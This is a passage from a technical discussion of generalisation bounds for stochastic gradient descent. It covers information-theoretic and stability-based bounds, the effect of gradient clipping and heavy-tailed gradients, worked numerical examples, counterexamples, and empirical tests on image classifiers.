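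4. The sum A/σ + Bσ² is smallest where its slope −A/σ² + 2Bσ is zero, at σ³ = A/(2B). Its value there is 3(A/2)^(2/3) · B^(1/3).

Putting A and B back in gives

expected generalisation gap ≤ (3/2) · ( (R²T/n) · Σₜ η²Vₜ · Tr(H) )^(1/3)

At the best σ, the trajectory term supplies two thirds of this total and the flatness term one third.

Suppose n = 50,000, R = 0.5, η = 0.1, the dispersion is 1 and training runs for 1,000 steps. Let the total curvature be 10, the amount a single weight contributed in the shallow valley of the weight-perturbation example. The best σ is then about 0.009, which makes the trajectory term 0.79 and the flatness term 0.40. Their sum gives a bound of 1.19, which is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1. Pensia's bound at the same settings was 0.07, but it relied on real noise with σ = 0.1. Virtual noise of that strength would raise the flatness term to 50.

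If the dispersion stays constant, the cube-root bound grows as T^(2/3), faster than Pensia's bound, which grows as √T, and it shrinks only as 1/n^(1/3). It is tighter when the dispersion decreases during training.

Besides the assumption in step 2, the derivation requires that the loss be sub-Gaussian and that the starting weights, learning rates and virtual noise not depend on the data. The loss must also have second derivatives, so the formula can't bound the gap in error rate, because the error on each example jumps between 0 and 1. Step 3 drops all higher-order terms, which is accurate only when the noise is small. In the example, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.28 per weight, and a real loss surface may be far from quadratic over such distances.

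Step 2 also changes what the formula penalises. Before step 2, the flatness term compares how much noise raises the training loss with how much it raises the population loss. If the valley is equally sharp in both, the two rises cancel and the sharpness is not penalised. After step 2, any sharpness is penalised. Reading the cube-root formula as evidence that flat valleys generalise better therefore relies partly on this loosening.

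Curvature also depends on how the weights are scaled. In a network of rectifier units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes Tr(H) but leaves every prediction the same. Neu and colleagues partly address this objection by allowing virtual noise of different strengths in different directions.

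### What the terms imply for clipping and weight perturbation

Clipping acts on the trajectory term. The mean of the gradients minimizes the expected squared distance to them, so the dispersion of clipped gradients is at most their average squared length, which is at most C². The proof also covers clipped updates because it doesn't require gₜ to be an exact gradient of the loss.

The dispersion can be far below C². For minibatches of two from the four-example set, treated as the whole population, it is 25.1 without clipping. With C = 1, minibatch clipping reduces it to 0.48 and per-example clipping to 0.13. The dispersion therefore distinguishes the two clipping rules, which have the same limit C².

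Weight perturbation acts on the flatness term, because it penalises the same rise in loss that the virtual noise causes in the proof. Wang and Mao designed one method for each term. Their clipping rule reacts when gradients grow, and their weight perturbation method is called Gaussian model perturbation.

The theorem doesn't prove that either method reduces overfitting. Lowering C from 1 to 0.5 in the example divides the limit on the dispersion by four and lowers the limit on the gap from 1.19 to 0.75, but the gap itself could still grow from 0.02 to 0.03 without contradicting either limit. The gap did grow under clipping in the experiments of Pascanu and colleagues.

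By the same reasoning, a smaller learning rate would help. Halving η at a fixed number of steps changes the formula exactly as halving every gradient does. If the slower run then needs twice as many steps, the limit returns to its earlier value. The same happens when clipping shortens nearly every gradient and training takes twice as long to compensate. Wang and Mao point out that a simple reading of their formula would contradict earlier experiments, in which large learning rates improved generalisation.

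When they varied the learning rate, the trajectory and flatness terms moved in opposite directions. Clipping could have a similar side effect, because it changes where training ends. A lower trajectory term might come with a sharper valley, and the formula alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. It gives a possible mechanism, which only experiments can confirm.

### Virtual noise fitted to the run

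The best strength for the virtual noise probably changes during training, as gradients shrink and the loss surface around the weights changes shape. Partohaghighi (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise*, lets the noise at each step depend on all earlier steps, but not on the current minibatch or anything later. Given those earlier steps, the noise is Gaussian, so the single-step argument still applies.

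The difficulty lies with the forecaster. If the strength of the noise depends on the real gradients, it depends on the training data, and a forecaster who sees only the shadow path has to guess it. When the noise is equally strong in all directions, a wrong guess adds

(d/2) · (r − 1 − ln r)

nats to that step, where r is the true variance divided by the guessed one. At r = 1.1 this is only 0.0023 nats per weight. For a million weights, though, it comes to about 2,300 nats per step, and 1,000 such steps put the limit on the gap at 4.8 for 50,000 examples and R = 0.5. The cost vanishes if the forecaster can work out the strength exactly, for instance because it follows a public schedule or depends only on the shadow path. In a large network, therefore, adapting the noise to private information about the run is expensive even when the forecaster's guess is close.

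Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, let the noise in their proof depend on the whole run, including the training set and later steps. A trained network's loss surface is flat in most directions and sharp in a few, so a proof can add a lot of noise along the flat ones. But the flat directions differ from run to run. Suppose that half of all training sets lead to a valley that is flat along the first weight and sharp along the second, and the other half to the reverse. Noise fixed in advance must be moderate in both directions, whereas noise chosen for each run can be large along whichever direction is flat.

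Peng and colleagues therefore subtract from each update a correction Δgₜ, which may depend on anything in the run, and then add ordinary virtual noise. They call the corrected path an omniscient trajectory. If gₜ now stands for the whole update, including the learning rate, the bound becomes

expected generalisation gap ≤ √( (R²/(nσ²)) · Σₜ E‖gₜ − E[gₜ] − Δgₜ‖² ) + penalty + flatness term

The penalty is the change that the corrections cause in the final training loss, minus the change they cause in the population loss. Without corrections, the formula reduces to Wang and Mao's trajectory and flatness terms. Good corrections cancel whatever is peculiar to one training run while moving the final weights mostly along flat directions, where the loss hardly changes. In a simplified form of the result, a network generalises well if runs on different training sets produce final weights that differ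 mainly along flat directions.

In the extreme case, each correction cancels the full difference between an update and its average over all training sets. The corrected path then depends only on its random start, so it contains no information about the data and has no gap. The trajectory term is therefore zero, and the remaining penalty equals the real network's gap. This makes the bound as tight as possible, but only because it restates the quantity it was meant to explain.

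Peng and colleagues come close to this case. The parameter λ in their formula sets how much weight the corrections give to shrinking the trajectory term. Their main experiments use λ = 10⁹, which makes the corrections cancel almost the whole difference. Their estimates are only a few percent above the measured gap, but the trajectory and flatness terms nearly vanish and the penalty makes up most of the total. The penalty depends heavily on population gradients, which they estimated from held-out images and call the major limitation of the bound. The close match therefore gives little support to the idea that clipping works by limiting information.

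### The noise that SGD already has

Wang and Mao (2022), in *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens*, used SGD's minibatch randomness in place of virtual noise. They treated each minibatch gradient as the full training set's gradient plus Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real fluctuation. For very small steps, this becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes motion driven by a steady force and random jolts. They trained two kinds of image classifier this way, and both performed much like the same networks trained with SGD. The theorems cover the Gaussian version, so they apply to SGD only as far as the two have similar generalization gaps.

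In the first theorem, each step contributes d · ln(h/d) minus the sum of the logarithms of the noise variances, where h is the average squared distance between the minibatch gradient and a reference vector that doesn't depend on the data. If the reference vector is zero and each minibatch holds one example, h is the average squared length of the examples' gradients, which per-example clipping limits to C². Wang and Mao see this as consistent with the use of clipping to improve generalisation.

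The second part of the formula weakens that link. Shortening every gradient by the same factor lowers h and the noise variances in the same proportion, so the two changes cancel. The learning rate drops out of the theorem for the same reason. Clipping can lower this limit only by changing the relative sizes of gradients, for example by shortening the gradients of outliers more than those of ordinary examples.

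The analysis also requires the noise to have some strength in every direction, but the gradients of 50,000 training examples can vary in at most 49,999 directions, and modern networks usually have far more weights than that. Wang and Mao acknowledge the problem and suggest restricting the analysis to a smaller space in which training takes place.

Their second theorem is tighter. For each weight, it uses the ratio of the gradient's variance across the population to its variance across the training set. Each step contributes the sum of the logarithms of these ratios, which is zero if the two variances always match. But small mismatches add up over many weights and steps. If the variance were 1% lower on the training set for each of a million weights, the limit on the gap after 1,000 steps would be about 7 for n = 50,000 and R = 0.5.

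Wang and Mao also derive bounds that ignore the path and look only at where training settles. They assume that the loss near a minimum is a quadratic bowl and that SGD keeps wandering around the bottom of it. Under further conditions on the curvature and the noise, the final weights form a Gaussian cloud with variance η/(2b) for each weight, where b is the minibatch size. Removing one training example moves the minimum by some distance D. For a loss between 0 and M, the gap is then at most about

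M · D · √( b/(2η) )

With b = 128, η = 0.1 and D = 0.001, this is 0.025 times M. The limit depends on stability, meaning how far a single example can move the result compared with the width of the cloud. For a given D, a larger learning rate widens the cloud and lowers this limit, but raises the trajectory term. Clipping could help by reducing D, but if it still shortens gradients near the minimum, it also weakens the minibatch noise, which narrows the cloud and raises the limit.

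## Proofs that clipping limits the influence of one example

Wang and Mao's last bound depends on how far the result moves when one training example is missing. An older theory, which makes no use of information, studies the same question under the name of stability. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced its best-known form, uniform stability, in 2002. Take two training sets S and S̃ that differ in a single example. A training procedure A is ε-uniformly stable if

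E[ℓ(A(S), z)] − E[ℓ(A(S̃), z)] ≤ ε

for every such pair of training sets and every example z. The expectation averages over the randomness in training, such as the order of the examples.

A stable procedure has a small gap, and the proof takes three steps.

1. Let z′ be a fresh example. The expected population loss is the average of ℓ(A(S), z′).
2. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set with z′ in place of its i-th example zᵢ. All the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so exchanging the roles of zᵢ and z′ changes no average. The expected population loss is therefore also the average of ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ).
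3. The expected gap is then the average, over all i, of ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S), zᵢ). Uniform stability limits each of these differences to ε on average.

The expected gap is thus exactly the amount by which an example's presence in the training set lowers the loss on that example.

### Two runs side by side

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) applies this idea to SGD. It compares two runs, one on S and one on S̃, that start from the same weights and draw examples in the same order. Suppose no example's gradient is longer than L, and the loss is convex and smooth, meaning that a gradient changes by at most κ times the distance the weights move.

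Most steps use an example that both training sets contain. On a smooth convex loss, such a step never moves the two runs further apart, provided the learning rate is at most 2/κ. With probability 1/n, a step draws the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most ηL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2ηL. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2ηLT/n. The loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, so

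ε ≤ 2ηL²T/n

With L = 1, η = 0.1 and n = 50,000, the limit on the gap is 0.004 after 1,000 steps and 0.4 after 100,000. Using minibatches of size b does not change the limit, because the replaced example is drawn b times as often but has 1/b the weight in each update.

For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at some minimum rate everywhere, each shared step brings the runs closer together, and the limit stops growing with T. In a neural network, a shared step can instead multiply the distance by up to 1 + ηκ. At ηκ = 0.1, a hundred such steps could magnify a small difference 14,000 times. A learning rate that falls in proportion to 1/t limits this growth, and *Train faster, generalize better* shows that the number of steps can then grow slightly faster than n.

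The limit is weak when L is large. In the four-example minibatch, the outlier makes L at least 20, so the limit is at least 400 times larger than for L = 1. Clipping caps L. The table shows how far the averaged gradient moves when an ordinary example replaces the outlier, with C = 1.

| Rule | Change in this minibatch | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 5.01 | no limit |
| Minibatch clipping | 1.31 | 2 |
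| Micro-batch clipping, pairs | 0.69 | 1 |
| Per-example clipping | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Replacing L with C in the argument above does not give a valid proof. The argument requires that shared steps never increase the distance between the two runs, and with clipping they can. Consider the bowl-shaped loss (w₁² + 100w₂²)/2, with one run at (100, 1) and the other at (102, 2). At η = 0.01, an ordinary step reduces the distance between them from 2.236 to 1.98. With clipping at C = 1, the distance rises slightly, to 2.238, because clipping shortens the two gradients by different factors.

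### A limit proportional to the threshold

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, avoid the problem by ignoring what happens on shared steps. The loss must be smooth but need not be convex. Their version of clipped SGD uses one example per step, starts from zero weights and returns the weights from a randomly chosen step.

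1. A clipped step has length at most ηC. After T steps each run is within ηCT of the start, so the two runs are at most 2ηCT apart.
2. The runs are identical until they draw the example that differs. The probability that they ever draw it is at most T/n.
3. The mean squared distance between the two results is therefore at most (2ηCT)² · T/n.
4. By smoothness, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' gradients, on any example, is at most

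ε = 2κηCT · √(T/n)

Halving the threshold halves this limit, but doubling the learning rate cancels the gain, as in Pensia's bound. Chen and colleagues obtain almost the same formula for normalised SGD, which rescales every step to a fixed length, so the stability here comes from short steps rather than from clipping in particular.

Chen and colleagues prove that the gradients of the training loss and the population loss at the final weights differ by at most 4ε on average, plus a term for sampling error. They chose gradients because no method is guaranteed to find the lowest point of a non-convex loss, so they aim for a point where the gradient is close to zero. Their result doesn't bound the usual gap between the two losses, which can have the same gradient at a point but very different values.

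The limit is also loose. With κ = C = 1, η = 0.1 and n = 50,000, ε is 28 after 1,000 steps, which is too large to be useful when typical gradients have a length of about 1. Step 1 of the proof allows the runs to move in opposite directions throughout training, even if they draw the differing example only at the very end. To get a guarantee that improves with more data, Chen and colleagues let the number of steps T grow as n^(1/3). Ignoring constants, this gives 37 steps for 50,000 examples, so the run would leave more than 99.9% of its data unused.

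### Heavy tails

Clipping should matter most when a few gradients are very large. Gradients have heavy tails when extreme lengths are far more common than under a Gaussian, and several studies have reported them in deep networks. Proofs for this case usually assume that the p-th power of a gradient's distance from the mean has a finite average, for some p between 1 and 2. If p is below 2, the variance can be infinite.

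Suppose the probability that a gradient is longer than x is x^(−1.5), for x above 1. The average length is 3, but one gradient in 32 is longer than 10 and one in a thousand is longer than 100. The longest among 50,000 is typically around 1,400, and among 5 million around 29,000. For Gaussian numbers, the same increase in data raises the largest value only from about 4.1 to 5.1 standard deviations. No finite L bounds every gradient length in the heavy-tailed case, so Hardt and colleagues' limit is infinite. At η = 0.1, a step on the longest of the 50,000 gradients moves the weights by about 140 without clipping and by 1 with C = 10.

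More data can then make training harder. Shestakov, Takáč and Gorbunov (2026), in *From Optimization to Generalization under Heavy-Tailed Data*, prove this for smooth, strongly convex losses whose gradients have roughly power-law tails, as in the example. Larger datasets are more likely to contain extreme examples, which come to dominate plain SGD, and clipping prevents training from getting harder as a result. In the example, the mean squared gradient length over a training set grows roughly as n^(1/3), so a hundred times as much data raises it almost fivefold. Clipping at 10 keeps it at about 9.7 for any n. Shestakov and colleagues also derive generalisation bounds that depend mainly on the gradients near the best weights.

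Clipping can also increase the population loss. Suppose a model has one weight, its loss is (w − z)²/2, and the four training examples are 0, 0, 0 and 20. Plain gradient descent settles at their average, 5. With per-example clipping at C = 1, it settles at 1/3, where three gradients of size 1/3 balance one clipped to size 1. If another 0 replaces the 20, the plain solution moves by 5 and the clipped solution by only 1/3, so clipping makes the procedure fifteen times as stable. If the 20 was a recording error, this is an improvement. But if a quarter of all new examples really are 20, clipping raises the population loss from 37.5 to 48.4.

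Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026), in *Clipped or Unclipped?*, prove that this kind of shift can occur whenever the noise is lopsided. They also find that any fixed threshold makes the final estimate more variable in a simple Gaussian problem. They compare clipped and unclipped SGD when the weights are averaged over the run and the noise has finite variance. In this setting, clipping need not improve accuracy even when the noise has heavy tails. Chen and colleagues' bound has the same trade-off, because its stability term grows with C while its term for the distortion from clipping grows as C falls. The best threshold therefore rises with the size of the training set, in proportion to n^(1/12) when p = 2. The bound shrinks at the same slow rate, so halving it takes about 4,000 times as much data.

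Clipping doesn't always beat plain SGD, even when the noise has very heavy tails. *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2025) reports a strongly convex experiment in which clipped SGD varied less from run to run than plain SGD at every noise level, though the gap narrowed as the tails got lighter. Yet plain SGD did much better under the heaviest tails, perhaps because the clipping thresholds were taken from theory without tuning and made the early steps very small.

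### Convex problems where clipping changes little

Zeng and Lei (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Methods*, give what they describe as the first stability bound for clipped SGD. They assume that the loss is smooth and convex, and that the p-th power of the gradient length, averaged over the training set, is at most Gᵖ. They bound the distance between the two runs on average over training sets and over the choice of replaced example, rather than in the worst case. For shared steps, they track how much the distortion from clipping differs between the two runs. This difference is zero whenever neither run clips its gradient.

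With a constant learning rate, one example per step and a moderate training loss, the root-mean-square distance is at most of the order of

√κ · η · (√(T/n) + T/n)

This is the same order as for SGD without clipping, probably because the chosen threshold is of the order of G · T^(1/p). If the threshold equals G · T^(1/p), at most one gradient in T can exceed it, so a run of T steps clips about one gradient or fewer. At T = 50,000 and p = 2, that threshold is about 224 times G. The theorem shows that such rare clipping does not harm stability, but it does not show that clipping helps.

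Zeng, Lei and Ying (2026), in *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, extend the method to problems in which one set of weights minimises a loss while another maximises it, as when two networks compete. A lower threshold is enough here, of the order of G · T^(1/4). At T = 50,000 this is 15 times G, and gradients could exceed it on up to 224 steps. The bound again has the same order with and without clipping, and the experimental results were consistent with this. Clipping could still halve the gap, because the order ignores constant factors, but neither paper provides evidence of such a benefit.

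### A bound that shrinks too fast

A more favourable result for clipping comes from Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*. They use virtual noise, and they assume only that the loss is sub-Gaussian or bounded. Neu's shadow path accumulates noise at every step. Xiong and colleagues instead add one fresh dose to the real weights each time, which keeps the flatness term small however long training runs. For minibatch clipping and a sub-Gaussian loss, their theorem is

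|expected generalisation gap| ≤ |flatness term| + √( (R²d/n) · Σₜ ln(1 + η²C²/σ²) )

For a bounded loss, the square root gives way to a term proportional to Cb/n. Both limits fall with the threshold.

Neither can be right as stated. Replacing 1,000 steps at η = 0.1 with 100,000 steps at η = 0.001 leaves the path of the weights nearly unchanged, yet at C = σ = 0.1 it shrinks the square root by a factor of about ten. Still smaller steps would bring the square root arbitrarily close to zero for any fixed σ. Making σ small enough could make the flatness term vanish too, so the theorem would rule out overfitting for any procedure with small enough steps, even though gradient descent with tiny steps can overfit as badly as any other kind.

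The fault seems to lie in adding up the information one step at a time. That works for Neu's shadow path because each position starts from the previous noisy one, but Xiong and colleagues' positions start again from the noise-free weights, which retain everything that training has extracted so far. They also trained one network, AlexNet, on CIFAR-10 with a clipping threshold of 5 and found less overfitting with clipping, a result that doesn't depend on the theorem.

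### Worst case and average

Uniform stability and the mutual information I(S;W) can give very different results for the same training procedure. Uniform stability measures the effect of the worst replacement in the worst training set, regardless of the data distribution. I(S;W) is an average over training sets drawn from one distribution, and it measures how much the weights depend on the whole sample. An example with a huge gradient that appears once in a million draws adds very little to I(S;W), but it affects uniform stability as much as if it were always present.

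The model that averages 100 examples, by contrast, has infinite I(S;W) but is stable if the data stay within a limited range, because replacing one example moves the average by a hundredth of the difference between the old example and the new one.

Added noise also counts differently. Zeng and Lei point out that Gaussian noise leaves their stability bound unchanged. Both runs can receive the same random numbers, which cancel when one subtracts one set of weights from the other. The information bounds for SGD, by contrast, depend on noise, real or virtual. (Differential privacy is a stricter form of stability that compares the whole distribution of the trained weights, so noise does count there.)

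Zhou, Liang and Zhang (2018) objected in *Understanding Generalization Error of SGD in Nonconvex Optimization* that existing stability bounds could not capture the effect of random labels, because they left out how training interacts with the data. Uniform stability defines ε as a worst case over datasets, so the same ε applies to random and true labels. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels had a gap of 0.90 between training and test error rates. If that gap is typical of the procedure, its ε for the error rate is at least 0.90, so uniform stability cannot explain why the gap was only 0.14 with the true labels. A clipped procedure with a small ε could not fit random labels at the same settings.

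## Tests of the information bounds: counterexamples and measured gaps

Unlike uniform stability, the information bounds depend on the data distribution, but they can be large even when the generalization gap is small. This happens when the training examples can be identified exactly from the trained weights, even though each example had very little effect on them. Several researchers have built problems in which this happens, and others have measured how closely the bounds follow the gap in real networks.

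### Weights that list the training set

*Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods* (Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple problem of this kind. Each example is a list of d numbers, all zero except for a 1 in a random position. The model has one weight per position, and its loss on an example is minus the weight at the position of the 1. The weight vector's Euclidean norm is at most 1. The model is trained by gradient descent on the whole training set, starting with all weights at zero.

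With 100 training examples and 20,000 positions, the construction prescribes 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001. If no two training examples share a position, training raises the weights at their 100 positions to 0.1 each and leaves the others at zero. The loss is −0.1 on every training example and averages about −0.0005 on new ones, so the gap is about 0.1. In general the gap is about 1/√n for n training examples, so it falls to 0.01 with 10,000 examples. The population loss is within 0.007 of the best possible value.

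The training set, however, can be identified from the weights. Given a real example and its ghost, the real one is the one whose position has a non-zero weight. This test fails only when the ghost shares a position with a training example, which has a chance of 1 in 200. The conditional mutual information (CMI) is therefore almost at its maximum of 100 · ln 2, or 69 nats. For problems of this type, Haghifam and colleagues proved that the gap is at most √(8 · CMI/n), which here is 2.35 for any number of examples. The gap in this problem can never exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative.

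Counting the information about one example at a time doesn't help. Knowing the weights narrows the position of a given training example from 20,000 possibilities to 100, which is ln 200, or 5.3 nats, of information, and this amount grows with n. Another variant, which counts only the information in the model's losses, also fails because the loss is −0.1 on a real example and usually 0 on its ghost.

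Clipping makes the mismatch easier to see. Every example's gradient in this problem has length 1, so per-example clipping at C = 0.5 halves all of them. The 100 weights end at 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the gap falls from 0.1 to 0.05. But the weights still list the same positions, so the information is the same as before. Clipping has halved the gap without removing any information. (It has not improved the model, whose population loss rises slightly, from −0.0005 to −0.00025.)

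### Marks that noise cannot hide

The proofs for ordinary SGD add virtual noise to the weights. Haghifam and colleagues built a second problem to test whether adding noise to the final weights could make the bound useful. Each example is a list of d coin flips, 0 or 1, and d is so large that at some positions all n training examples have a 0 by chance. The loss contains a term that makes gradient descent move the weights at these positions by one learning-rate step, while the other weights stay much closer to zero. The moved weights identify the training set, because a ghost example has a 1 at about half of these positions.

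With 20 examples, the construction has about 630 million weights, of which roughly 600 carry a mark of size 0.005. The loss also grows with the squared length of the weight vector. Because there are so many weights, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.00004 per weight has a total length of 1 and raises the population loss by about 0.5. The marks are 125 times larger than that standard deviation, so noise strong enough to hide them would ruin the model.

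Haghifam and colleagues proved that for large n, no strength of virtual noise makes the bound shrink, even when it is chosen with knowledge of the data distribution, although the true gap falls as 1/√n. The proof covers only noise that is equally strong in every direction. It also needs a loss with sharp corners and a number of weights that grows exponentially with the number of examples, so it doesn't rule out that virtual noise could give a shrinking bound for smoother losses.

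### Every accurate learner

These two problems concern gradient descent, but Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proved a similar result for all learning procedures. The loss is ‖w − z‖², the squared distance between the weights and an example, and each of the d coordinates of an example is either 1/√d or −1/√d. An accurate learner has to use the data to estimate how often each coordinate is positive. Livni showed that for any accurate learner there is a distribution on which I(S;W) grows in proportion to d, unless the number of examples also grows with d. Adding noise does not avoid this, because noise strong enough to remove the information also makes the learner inaccurate.

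For example, suppose all coordinates are fair coin flips and the weights are the average of 100 examples. The gap is 2/100 = 0.02 for any number of coordinates d. But the average determines how many of the 100 examples were positive in each coordinate. That is about 3 nats of information per coordinate, or 3 million nats for a million coordinates. The loss lies between 0 and 4, so R is at most 2, and Xu and Raginsky's theorem bounds the gap by about 490. The single-example version of the theorem gives a bound of 200.

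Much of this failure comes from taking R from the range of the loss. When the coordinates are independent, the loss of any fixed w hardly varies from one example to the next, and the exact R for a million coordinates is 0.002. The single-example limit is then 0.2 and no longer depends on d. Using the exact R does not fix the failure in the list-of-positions problem. There, a weight vector with all its length on one position has a loss of −1 on rare examples and 0 on the rest, and R shrinks only very slowly as the number of positions grows. The single-example limit is still at least 0.73 for 100 examples and stays above 0.7 for any number of examples.

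CMI cannot grow with d, since each example contributes at most ln 2 nats. Livni asked whether any learner could reach the best possible accuracy, an excess loss of order 1/√n, with a CMI well below √n. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) showed in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that none can. If a learner's population loss is within ε of the best on every distribution, its CMI is at least of order 1/ε² on some distribution, which can depend on the learner. The best learners need about 1/ε² examples to reach that accuracy, so on that distribution their CMI/n stays constant and the bound does not shrink as n grows.

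A learner with more data than it needs can get around this by discarding most of it. If it uses only 100 of its 10,000 examples, its CMI is at most 69 nats, which limits the generalization gap to 0.12 for a loss between 0 and 1. But its error is then about 1/√100 = 0.1 above the best possible. The CMI bound therefore still can't account for a learner that uses all of its data well.

Attias and colleagues also built an attacker that sees the trained model and one example at a time, and rarely mislabels a fresh example as a training example. It still identifies a constant fraction of the training examples. They call these examples memorised, but this is a weaker condition than fitting an example in a way the model could not have learned from the other examples. In the list-of-positions problem, an attacker could identify almost the whole training set even though the model gains only 0.1 in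 loss on each example.

The proof requires at least on the order of n² · ln n weights for n training examples. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training examples, that is 27 billion weights, ignoring constants, far more than researchers usually use on that dataset. The proof also chooses a worst-case data distribution for each learner. So although these results prove that a model can generalise without keeping its information about the training set small, they don't prove that information bounds fail for ordinary image classifiers.

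### Putting stability back

Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, traced the failure to the assumption that the loss is merely bounded. That assumption enters the bound as a constant, which does not shrink with more data. Their proof compares the loss on one example under two models, one trained with that example and one trained with a replacement. If β is the largest change in loss that a replacement can cause, with the random choices in training held fixed, then

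|expected generalisation gap| ≤ (√2 · β/n) Σᵢ √I(W;Zᵢ)

The stability β replaces R in Bu and colleagues' bound. Wang and Mao also derived a version with a new kind of CMI. Given two models whose training sets differ in one example, and an example that only one of them trained on, the new CMI measures how well someone can tell which model trained on it. It is at most ln 2 per example, which limits the gap to 1.18 · β.

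In the list-of-positions problem with 100 examples, replacing one example changes the loss by at most β = 0.14. This makes the new bound 0.17, while the true gap is 0.1. The bound and the gap both shrink as 1/√n. The improvement comes entirely from β, because the information per example stays roughly constant, as Wang and Mao acknowledge. Stability alone already bounds the gap by 0.14, so the information factor makes the bound slightly worse in this problem.

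In other problems the information factor keeps the bound small. Suppose each example is a fair coin toss, z = 1 or −1, the model has a single weight w between −1 and 1, and the loss is −wz. The weight with the lowest training loss is 1 if most tosses came up 1 and −1 otherwise. Replacing one toss can flip the majority and with it the model, so β is 2 however many tosses there are. But the weight has only two possible values, so it can carry at most ln 2 nats of information about the tosses. With 101 tosses, Xu and Raginsky's theorem limits the gap to 0.12, and the true gap is 0.08. Stability works well when many models are possible but replacing one example barely changes the result.

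Peng and colleagues reached the 1/√n rate with their corrected trajectories for SGD. For each training example, they move the trained weights to the average of the weights that training would have produced with other examples in its place. The moved weights depend only on the other training examples, so, given those, they contain no information about the example that was replaced. Only the move then adds to the bound on the generalization gap, by at most twice its length when the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. In the list-of-positions problem the move is about 0.1 long, so the bound is 0.2. Their general formula, which needs only the learning rate and the number of steps, gives 16/√n at the same settings, which has the right rate but equals 1.6 for 100 examples.

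Peng and colleagues conclude that an accurate learner may memorise a lot and still be close to an imaginary one that memorises little. The imaginary learner has to know the data distribution because it computes an average over it. The distance between the two learners is again a measure of stability, and the information term in the proof is zero. Both replies therefore recover the correct rate by measuring how far one example moves the result, not by showing that the weights contain little information.

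### Width and label noise

Counterexamples are worst cases, so the bounds could still describe ordinary networks well. Wang and Mao tested their cube-root formula for SGD on a one-hidden-layer network trained on MNIST and on AlexNet, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the networks' width and the proportion of labels they replaced with random ones in both the training and test data. They estimated the gradient dispersion from minibatches and the curvature with standard software, then compared the formula's value with the difference between test and training loss.

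The estimated bound followed the trend of the gap in every case. It also fell as the networks became wider, whereas classical bounds based on the number of weights rise. The fall is consistent with wider networks often generalising better. The comparison shows only that the trends match. Wang and Mao plotted both curves on a logarithmic scale, on which a bound that is always ten times the gap runs parallel to it.

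### The rise and fall of gradient dispersion

In the same experiments, the gradient dispersion unexpectedly fell, rose and fell again over a training run, most clearly when some labels were wrong. Wang and Mao call this double descent, a term that usually describes the same pattern in test error, which can occur as a network grows.

1. At first the dispersion drops quickly and stays very low. Training and test accuracy rise together, so the gap is small and the network seems to be learning real patterns.
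2. The dispersion then climbs to a peak. Training accuracy continues to rise while test accuracy falls away from it, and with noisy labels the network is mostly memorising the wrong ones.
3. Finally the dispersion falls to a low value again. Training accuracy reaches its maximum and test accuracy its minimum.

The timing depends on the dataset and the level of label noise. The first phase tends to be shorter on simple or clean data, perhaps because the useful patterns are easier to find. Wang and Mao interpret the low point between the first two phases as the boundary between generalisation and memorisation, and base their clipping rule on it.

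The peak probably occurs because random labels have no common pattern. A network that has learned the real pattern is wrong mainly on the mislabelled examples, and their gradients point in unrelated directions, so gradients differ between minibatches. Once the network has fitted those labels too, all the gradients are small. If so, the rise in dispersion is a symptom of memorisation, though it may also contribute to memorisation.

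Dispersion at a single step predicts the gap poorly, because it is low both when the gap is smallest and when it is largest. The bound avoids this problem by using the sum of dispersion over all steps, which still includes the peak after dispersion falls. But because every term is positive, the sum also grows during a run in which the gap stays small.

### Batch size

Peng and colleagues tested the same formula on ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, with CIFAR-10. For each setting, they trained six models on different random subsets of the training images, because the bounds involve averages over training sets. They trained with ordinary cross-entropy but capped it when measuring the gap and the bounds, because the theorems need a loss without extreme values.

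As the minibatches became smaller, the true gap shrank but Wang and Mao's bound rose. Its flatness term moved in roughly the right direction, but its trajectory term increased. If the batch size falls from 128 to 32 with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, the number of steps T quadruples. The dispersion at each step also roughly quadruples, because an average of fewer gradients fluctuates more, so its sum over all the steps grows about sixteenfold. The bound contains the cube root of the product of T and this sum, so it quadruples unless the curvature falls substantially. Wang and Mao had already found that batch size moves their two terms in opposite directions.

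Peng and colleagues' bound rises and falls with the generalization gap as batch size, learning rate, amount of training data, label noise, width, depth and weight decay vary. Some older bounds miss the improvement from stronger weight decay. The trajectory term in Peng and colleagues' bound still responds to the learning rate in the wrong direction, but this has little effect on the total because the trajectory and flatness terms are close to zero and the penalty term makes up most of the bound.

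That penalty is nearly the gap itself, estimated with population gradients from held-out images. The bound therefore tracks the gap for much the same reason that an estimate from a test set does.

### Why tracking the gap doesn't establish the cause

A bound must track the generalisation gap across the tested settings to explain how the gap changes there, but this does not show that the quantities in the bound cause the changes. For example, random labels force a network to memorise, which widens the gap, and also make the gradients disagree, which raises their dispersion. Both would rise with label noise even if dispersion had no effect on the gap.

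The formula tracks the generalization gap when label noise or network width changes, but it moves in the opposite direction when the minibatch size changes. Clipping and added noise, like minibatch size, alter the training step, so the formula's success with label noise is weak evidence that it describes their effects.

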